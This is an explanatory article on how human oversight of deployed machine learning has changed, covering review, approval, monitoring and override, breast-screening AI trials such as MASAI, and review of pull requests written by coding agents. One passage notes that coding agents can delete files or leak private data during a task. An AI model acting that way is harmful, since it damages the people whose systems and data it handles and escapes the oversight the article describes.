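# How the role of human oversight of deployed machine learning systems has changed over time

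## What human oversight consists of

Human oversight of a machine learning system means the ways people check, authorise, watch, correct or stop the system while it is in use. A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Even a system that is nearly always right can fail on a case unlike those it learned from, and its makers often cannot predict which case that will be. Hospitals, software companies and carmakers therefore have people oversee these systems.

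Human oversight takes four forms. Review means examining an output to judge whether it is right. Approval means that an action cannot go ahead until someone authorises it. Monitoring means watching the system's behaviour or performance across many cases over time to detect problems. Override means rejecting, replacing, interrupting or reversing what the system has decided or done.

Researchers differ on whether monitoring a system's overall performance is part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with authority to influence its operation or effects. It treats performance monitoring as an additional duty that an overseer may have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts such monitoring as oversight. Its definition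 covers anyone assigned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce risk, including developers who study its behaviour in aggregate. The broader definition fits practice better. A hospital that checked every report but never looked at the overall error rate could easily miss drift, a change over time in a model's inputs, or in their relation to outcomes, that can make the model less accurate.

### An X-ray and a change to a program

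Suppose a hospital runs a model on its chest X-rays. The model marks regions that may show disease and gives a probability for each finding. Gaube and colleagues describe who does what with a very similar tool, one that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, and the same roles apply here.

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, does the review. She has the X-ray, the patient's history and the model's marks, and she can accept the marks, ignore them or search for what they missed. She gives approval by signing the report, and until she does, the doctor who ordered the scan has no diagnosis to act on. A clinical safety officer does the monitoring, using a dashboard that summarises false alarms and missed findings over weeks. The officer can see patterns that no single radiologist would notice, but cannot correct that morning's report on a particular patient.

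People can override a system at two scales. The radiologist can reject the model's finding for one patient. The head of the clinical service can suspend the tool for a whole group of conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

The engineering case involves an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. A developer asks the agent to fix a fault in a company's billing program. The agent reads the files, edits some of them, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that someone checks before merging.

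A coding agent may pause many times to ask the developer whether it can run a command or access a file. The developer, who may see little more than the command itself, answers yes or no. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this makes one person both the user, who wants the job finished, and the overseer, who is supposed to be willing to hold it up. The paper also describes approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from authorising many routine requests.

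A second developer then reviews the pull request, reading the altered lines alongside the test results. This reviewer can demand changes or refuse the merge, but the pull request shows the finished edit and little of how the agent produced it. After the new version is deployed, engineers monitor its error rates, and they can also study the agent's logs across hundreds of tasks. To override the agent, the first developer can interrupt it mid-task, and anyone with the right access can later revert the change. Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files and leaked private data among the harms an agent can do, but reverting the code does not retrieve data that has already left the company.

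The radiologist reviews and approves with one signature, but the developer's case shows that these are separate acts. A person can approve without reviewing, by clicking yes without reading, or review without approving, by auditing a sample of reports sent out last month.

Gaube and colleagues sort this work into layers. Real-time oversight means dealing with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing many outputs and changing the system, its users' training or the way they work. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders the retraining of a model. One person may hold roles in several layers. For example, a radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the safety officer that the same mistake keeps recurring. Writing the roles down can expose gaps. When Gaube and colleagues did this for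 an AI hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers were describing the division of work between person and computer long before machine learning was common. The best-known scheme comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles that people steered from a distance. In one system of that period, an operator gave a robot arm a string of commands, such as the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, watched the arm carry them out, and could seize control by pulling on the stick or pressing a stop button. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible arrangements in ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the form that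 most later writers use. In paraphrase it runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
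8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only when its own program calls for it.
10. The computer does everything and takes no account of the person.

The scale was adopted well beyond submarines. The FAA (2003), the US aviation regulator, included a table of automation levels in its human factors design standard. But a single number describes a whole system poorly, so Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different level. The X-ray model does much of the analysis but carries out no actions. The coding agent performs all four functions, and a person is involved mainly at the permission prompts and the merge. The scheme still describes how a single task gets done, so it has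 no obvious place for the safety officer who watches a thousand X-rays without deciding any of them.

People also describe oversight more loosely in terms of loops. A system with a human in the loop cannot complete its task without a person's contribution, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the two differ in the person's causal role, rather than in distance from the system as the words suggest. The person in the loop is constitutive because no output takes effect without their contribution. The person on the loop is corrective because the process runs to its end by default and the person can only prevent, change or override the result. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

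On the ten-level scale, this break falls between levels 5 and 6. If the person is absent or inattentive, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The scale treats this as a step like any other, but that difference probably makes it the most important one for anyone deciding how to staff a system.

The test is clear even in awkward cases. A radiologist who signs every report is in the loop, even if the signing has become mechanical, because the report cannot go out unsigned. An engineer who watches a new release for an hour and leaves it alone is on the loop. Her watching did not affect that release, but she would have stopped a bad one.

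Corrective work also varies in its timing. Baum and Laux separate three modes:

- Real-time correction, in which a person watches and can step in before an output takes effect. A batch of results that waits overnight for a check still belongs here, since what counts is whether the person can act in time.
- Delayed correction, in which a person reads logs or audits after the event and can only improve later outputs.
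- Advance correction, in which a person sets limits on what the system may do before it runs, and revises them in the light of how it behaves.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of delayed oversight. Eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months reviewing the logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 students, reading each conversation long after the student had received the answer. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, so the comments were added to the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

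A single machine can put the same person in several positions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking is over before anyone could correct it, so people can influence it only by adjusting beforehand how readily the brakes come on.

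In that last case, nobody can affect the individual output before it takes effect, which is close to what people usually mean by "out of the loop." Automation researchers also use the phrase for a less visible problem, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as people losing track of what is happening after they shift from doing the work to watching it. These people can still intervene, but they no longer know when to do so.

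Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, so a person who must click "approve" for the process to continue is, in that capacity, part of the process and not an overseer. This is hard to accept in full. They are right that requiring approval doesn't show that anyone reviewed the case, but a radiologist who reviews it and refuses to sign has prevented harm by any ordinary standard. They answer that one person can hold both roles, though being needed to run the process gives that person familiarity with it at the expense of distance. Where the same person must hold both roles, they recommend an independent overseer at a higher layer, or a design that reveals disagreements between the person's judgment and an outside benchmark.

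### What an overseer needs

A person can be in or on the loop and still be unable to help. Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as one who can reduce risk, and they set out four conditions that such an overseer must meet.

The first is causal power, meaning that the person must be able to change the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for the admissions officer to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. The person lacks this power if the stop button is broken or their workplace routinely ignores objections. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from 2020. The English exams regulator used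 an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Epistemic access, the second condition, means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect. The radiologist can examine the image closely but perhaps knows very little about why the model marked it as it did. The developer at a permission prompt may fully understand the command but have no idea why the agent proposed it.

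The next condition is self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails because of the job rather than the person. The last condition is fitting intentions. The overseer has to want to reduce the risk, and a conflicting duty can interfere with that just as malice can. The developer who must both finish the billing fix by Friday and police the agent writing it has such a conflict.

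Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility, so in their view effectiveness consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer if it gave them no real power or no usable information.

The conditions also interact, sometimes perversely. Time pressure reduces operators' knowledge and, when they have only a fraction of a second to intervene, their power as well. Accountability can make people more careful, but if only overriding the system requires a report, some will accept doubtful outputs. The EDPS also worries that operators hold back for fear that the system will turn out to have been right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, weakens knowledge and eventually self-control.

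Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of it a given setting requires. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding standards: the person can take over when the system fails; the person can spot the system's errors; the person and system together do better than either would alone. The two approaches are complementary, because the four conditions can help explain why oversight isn't working once its results show a problem.

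### Bainbridge's argument

Automation tends to weaken the four conditions. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made this case in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate, and little thought is given to supporting the person who must do them. These tasks usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

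A person who takes over from an automated system needs skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand brings it smoothly to the new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. After a long period of only monitoring the machine, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. The person taking over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that knowledge. Operators usually have to step in when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less.

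Bainbridge argued that monitoring, though it looks like the easier of the two jobs, is in one sense impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

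Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a person. A company installs the computer because it makes the decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check that it is making them properly. That person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall, and it is unclear how useful that assessment is if human judgment was not good enough for the task in the first place.

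Bainbridge's short paper reasons from other people's studies, and not all of its points apply equally well to machine learning. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. A developer supervising a coding agent has the opposite problem because, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, the agent produces plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them. The point about skill applies more directly. A radiologist who still reads every X-ray stays in practice, at least for now, but a developer who has stopped writing code may not. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

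She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if the plant's managers find that laughable, paying for a simulator. The systems that work best, and so rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training their operators.

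## Review in medicine: how doctors check what a model reads in an image

Breast screening gives the fullest record of how doctors' review of a model's readings has changed, because screening programmes count the readings, the women they call back, the cancers they find and many of those they miss. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the programme recalls a woman for more tests if they see something suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. The gain from a second reader is small. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per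 1,000 women than single reading did.

Software has changed two things about this work: when the radiologist sees the machine's opinion, and how many radiologists look.

### Marks after the reading

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots on the image. The radiologist first read the mammogram without the marks and reached a judgment. She then switched them on, looked again at each marked spot and decided whether to change her mind. She could add a finding because of a mark, but she was not meant to drop one of her own because the software hadn't marked it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes studies that followed this order, in which the radiologist recorded one reading before seeing the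 marks and another immediately after.

The software marked far too many places. In a 2003 reading test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read old mammograms from 120 women. All had been reported as negative, but 31 of the women were found to have cancer before their next screening. The software made 340 marks, nearly three per woman. It marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer, and found the right place in only 16 of the 31 with it. With the marks, the radiologists recognised 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without them. But they also wanted to recall 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more.

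Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from ordinary practice at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using the software during that time. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found rose only slightly, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

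Many radiologists disliked the study. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection* reported that they criticized its design but also worried that colleagues were misusing the software. Carol Lee, who chaired the breast imaging commission of the American College of Radiology, said nobody knew how widespread the misuse was. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* described contrary evidence from a radiologist named Gromet, whose group found that the marks helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. The seven facilities had seen only 156 women with cancer after they adopted the software, too few to settle whether it helped find the disease.

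Lehman and colleagues studied many more cases and used digital images instead of film. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, from 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the readers caught, was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was almost identical, and so was the number of cancers found, at 4.1 per 1,000 women. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience does not explain it.

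The study included 107 radiologists who read images both with and without the software, often because they worked at several sites. They caught 89.6% of cancers without it and 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this result, since it comes from a subgroup and the facilities may have used the software on harder cases. But they also point to an earlier experiment in which radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible lesion if the software had not marked it.

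That would make sense if radiologists had stopped following the intended order. A radiologist who finishes her own search before looking at the software's marks can only gain from them. If she glances at the marks early, or searches less carefully because they are coming, unmarked areas start to look safe. Registry data can't show which happened. The marks were also poor prompts. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view of the software, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer.

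*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported an early randomised trial among 31,057 women that compared one reader using detection software with two readers working without it. Both approaches found nearly the same number of cancers, but the single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests. The trial examined whether software could replace the second reader, a question that screening programmes have since returned to.

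### Marks during the reading

Reading everything twice takes time, and later systems show radiologists the software's findings as they read. These systems also use deep learning, in which a program learns what cancer looks like from very large numbers of example images. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a test of one such system. With it, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading time stayed at about two and a half minutes per case. With the older software, finding more cancers had mostly meant raising more false alarms, but in this test both measures improved.

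The radiologist no longer forms her own judgment before she sees the machine's result. Experiments with deliberately false advice have shown that this matters most when the machine is wrong. Some hospitals therefore withhold the software's result until the radiologists meet to discuss a difficult case, which Lång and colleagues mention as an option for limiting automation bias.

Software that drafts reports reverses the original order. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read, an Aidoc product that analyses a chest X-ray and writes preliminary report text. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit Aidoc to sell the product. A radiologist who works from such a draft starts with the machine's conclusions in full sentences, so her review is closer to editing.

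### MASAI: the score comes first

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, is the largest randomised test so far of a different arrangement, in which software also settles how many radiologists look. It enrolled about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Half had the usual two readers without AI. Lång and colleagues describe what happened to the other half:

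1. The software gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 went to two, the second of whom could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist saw the score at the outset. She read the images without marks and then, if the score was 8 or higher, with them.
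4. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, she had instructions to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false.
5. In every case a radiologist made the decision, and could refer a doubtful one to a meeting of two radiologists.

MASAI kept the old rule about marks, but radiologists received the score, which is also an assessment of the case, before they looked at the images. If the software failed to produce a score, as happened for 306 of the first 40,000 women, radiologists read the examination in the usual way.

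Lång and colleagues reported early results from the first 80,000 women, mainly to check that the trial was safe to continue. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) covered the cancers found among all the participants. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. These include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which are the best sign of what screening has missed. The figures in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), with two exceptions. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women comes from the expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the workload figure comes from Lång and colleagues' report on the first 80,000 women.

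| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The workload fell by 44%, which Lång and colleagues estimate would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading at 50 examinations an hour. The 12% drop in interval cancers, roughly 82 women against 93, could easily be chance. But the trial was designed to show only that interval cancers would not rise by 20% or more, and Contemporary OB/GYN's *Trial shows higher sensitivity with AI-supported breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that it met this standard.

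Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients. In the first 80,000 women, readers with AI found 60 in situ cancers, compared with 38 for readers without it. The abnormal cells in these cancers had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and a few of the extra ones would never have harmed anyone. The later analysis reassures the European panel because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

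### What changed for the radiologist

Double reading gives every mammogram the same attention, whereas MASAI concentrated attention on the examinations that the AI scored as riskiest. Among the nearly 40,000 women in the AI group whom Lång and colleagues analysed, only 7% of examinations had a risk score of 10, but these contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found a cancer in about one in 14 of these examinations, compared with about one in 5,000 of those scored 1 to 7. At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would read for 100 hours per cancer in the low-risk group, compared with about four hours in the group without AI. Bainbridge's warning about watching a display on which almost nothing happens applies closely to this low-risk reading.

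Lång and colleagues expected and wanted the score to influence the readers. Their stated rationale was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI." They hypothesised that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew a case was low-risk and miss less if they knew it was high-risk. This position is unusual in a literature that mostly treats influence from the machine as contamination, but it is reasonable, since doctors read an image differently when they know the patient has a lump.

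Lång and colleagues concluded that there was no harmful automation bias because false positives had not increased. But false positives reveal only one kind of over-reliance, in which a radiologist trusts a high score too much and recalls healthy women. A radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss a cancer, and nobody will know until it appears months later. The interval cancers reported in 2026 are therefore better evidence, and they are reassuring for these radiologists over this period. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow over time as radiologists come to regard the software as safe.

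The trial tested the marks, the score and the instruction to recall the top 1% together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre. Of its 16 radiologists, 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

A software update can also move women from one reader to two, or from two to one, without anyone at the hospital changing the rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so more of those women would get two readers under the MASAI rule. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

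### One radiologist and one machine

In MASAI at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software's result did not count as a vote. Other researchers have treated the software as a separate reader. In a Stockholm study led by Karin Dembrower, radiologists read without seeing the software's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that if the software's score passed a set level, the case went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hiding the results kept the human and machine judgments independent. The 1998 order of reading had the same aim but relied on the radiologist's self-discipline.

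The Stockholm team found that one radiologist plus the software performed about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. The software alone also performed about as well as two radiologists. Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher, concluded that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads." His evidence supports replacing one radiologist more strongly than replacing both, because radiologists in the study still met to decide which flagged women to recall.

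*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low partly because the follow-up lasted 39 months, so many cancers that appeared later counted as misses. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the original threshold for flagging a woman would have been wrong for live use, and the researchers had to reset it.

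Some programmes already use AI without waiting for more trials. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several in Sweden and Denmark do, largely because they are short of radiologists. Any programme that adopts the MASAI rule in effect removes the second reader for about nine women in ten.

England is testing the change on a much larger scale before deciding whether to adopt it. In November 2026 it launched a trial that, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that the trial will test at 30 sites whether software can replace the second reader.

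### Results that no doctor reads

A few systems issue a result on their own. The first one the FDA authorised, in 2018, was IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph both eyes. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that they do not and should come back in a year. No doctor interprets the photographs first. In the trial behind the authorisation, with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

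The software can be useful even though it misses roughly one patient in eight, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination and would otherwise have no test at all. That argument is weaker in a screening programme where two specialists already read every image.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It issues a final report only when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and passes everything else to a radiologist. A hospital can first run it on past images, then have radiologists check its normal reports for a while before it issues any without review.

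Mammography may be the next area where radiologists stop directly reviewing some images. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that Vara obtained a European certificate in September 2026 for software that can report normal screening mammograms in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. Screening programmes don't have to use it this way. Germany's, for example, requires two independent radiologists.

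With all three systems, a doctor sees any false alarm and can correct it. But a patient whose disease the system misses goes home with a normal result that no doctor has checked, and the mistake is discovered later, if at all. People can still oversee such a system by auditing a sample of its normal results or adjusting its threshold, but neither helps a patient it has already cleared.

Every woman in MASAI had a human reader, but the trial gives a rough idea of what could happen if software cleared some women by itself. If it had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7 among the first 40,000 women screened with AI, radiologists would have been spared about 30,000 readings, around two thirds of those they still did. They would also have had no chance to find six of the 244 cancers. Clearing scores of 8 and 9 as well would have raised that number to 36.

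Six may be too low, because the radiologists knew these cases had low scores and perhaps looked less hard than they would have otherwise. They also had information the software lacked. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls came from symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. A programme that stops having a radiologist read low-risk mammograms will need someone else to notice those reports.

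### Radiologists' objections

Some radiologists would rather AI didn't read images at all. Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, discusses two of them, William Boonn and Woojin Kim of the University of Pennsylvania, who have started a company to have AI take over paperwork and leave the reading to people. Blackstone, a doctor herself, replies that "paperwork never missed a cancer" and that the errors happen in reading. MASAI supports her point about errors, since two radiologists without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. But it doesn't support removing radiologists from the reading, because radiologists and software together got better results.

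The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK professional body, takes a milder line. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, it welcomes the English trial but warns that the tool will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The trial is unlikely to meet that need because its results are years away, and even the MASAI arrangement needs experienced people to read alone.

Training those people is a harder problem. In the Swedish programme, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, so a colleague can notice a beginner's mistakes. When nine in ten mammograms have only one reader, much of that contact disappears. Lång and colleagues expect that programmes will have to revise the two-year experience rule for single reading. MASAI could not test how well radiologists read after training mostly with the software, because nearly all of its readers had learned the work before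 the software was introduced.

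## Review in software engineering: who reads code written by AI

Software teams have long had one developer write a change to a program and another read it before it goes into use, somewhat like the double reading of mammograms. AI has changed this arrangement more than it has changed radiology. In breast screening, it took over part of the second reader's work, but in software engineering it now often writes the change and, in some teams, does part of the review as well.

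### How code review works

The developer who makes a change, called the author, works on a separate copy of the code, or branch, and then opens a pull request to merge it into the main code. Before someone merges the branch, a server runs the project's automated tests on the new version and a reviewer reads the diff, which shows every added and deleted line. GitHub, which hosts many of the world's software projects, can block any merge until the tests pass and it has approval from an account other than the author's.

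Michael Fagan of IBM published a method for formal code inspections in 1976. As Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, most teams now use a lighter version to catch faults, teach newcomers the team's standards, and spread knowledge of the code beyond the person who wrote it.

Many projects are less strict than this with their own members. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 953 pull requests by people and 1,059 by agents in five projects. Of the people's pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% were merged anyway, usually by the person who wrote them. Only 12% of the unapproved agent pull requests were merged. At least in those five projects, the requirements for merging were stricter for agents' work than for people's. A fair comparison therefore measures the review of agents' code against the review people's code actually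 gets, which is often less than the textbook procedure.

### From typing code to directing agents

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021, suggested the next few words or lines as the developer typed. The developer read each suggestion before accepting it, and a colleague later read the pull request, so two people had seen the code.

By 2025, agents could take a written task and return a whole pull request, so a developer might first see the code as a finished diff. That December, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days and that the agent had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). At more than eight a day, he could hardly have given each one the attention he would once have given code he typed himself.

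Companies then began using AI to review code as well. At Cloudflare, a new change goes first to as many as seven AI reviewers, which specialise in areas such as security or performance. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single review. Anthropic advises companies to run the same AI checks on every pull request and to have people judge whether the change does what was planned and whether its risk is acceptable. A developer who works this way spends much of the day telling one agent what to build and then telling it to fix the problems another agent has found. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, writing code rarely slows the Claude Code team down any more, but verification, review and security do.

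### How often anyone reviews an agent's work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used a 2025 dataset to study 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI reviewers alone had commented on another 22.7%, and people had visibly taken part in only 15.9%.

People wrote 28% of the review comments. Of these human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failed style check, and 7% dealt with other automated tools. The study counts the remaining 65% as human review, but that category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

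A maintainer can read a short change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting, so a missing comment does not prove that nobody reviewed the code. Duma and colleagues classed such cases as unreviewed because they could not tell them apart from real neglect. Code can also be wrongly counted as reviewed, since anyone can type "lgtm" without reading it.

The same study's comparison of agents with people is less alarming. In projects that had pull requests from both, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But the kind of participation differed. Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests and less than 2% of those on the people's.

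Agarwal and colleagues followed review over a longer period, using more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects, up to February 2026. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no recorded human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for people's stayed at about 14%. In the typical project, the share for agents was close to zero throughout, so the fall came from a minority of projects that had been merging agents' work without review. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent pull requests merged all of them without review. By February 2026, 13% did.

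These results are compatible with the first set because Duma and colleagues counted every pull request, including those that nobody merged, and their data predate most of the improvement. But agents may still get less attention when they come from outside a project. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) looked at 2,232 pull requests from contributors who lacked permission to change the project's code directly. Other people or tools reviewed 82.7% of those written by people and 63.6% of those written by agents. Some of that gap may come from maintainers ignoring pull requests from strangers' agents rather than merging them unread.

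People can review more AI-written code without reading it more closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all, over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

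Yu and colleagues think reviewers had probably fallen into a habit of approving. But the study did not measure code quality, and the agents' code may have improved enough to justify the extra approvals. An approval also tends to need fewer comments than a refusal, so comments would have dropped somewhat even if reviewers read as carefully as before. The study's data end at about the point where unreviewed merges begin to decline. It is quite possible that more of the agents' pull requests now get a reader while the regular reviewers read less closely.

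### When the person who gave the task is the only reviewer

The same data can support opposite conclusions about whether review has become more independent. The table shows Agarwal and colleagues' breakdown of who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
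| Only the author, or the developer who directed the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author depends on who counts as the author. If the agent does, the developer who gave it the task counts as a separate reviewer, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48% for pull requests written by people. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is the author, and the share for agents drops to 25.4%.

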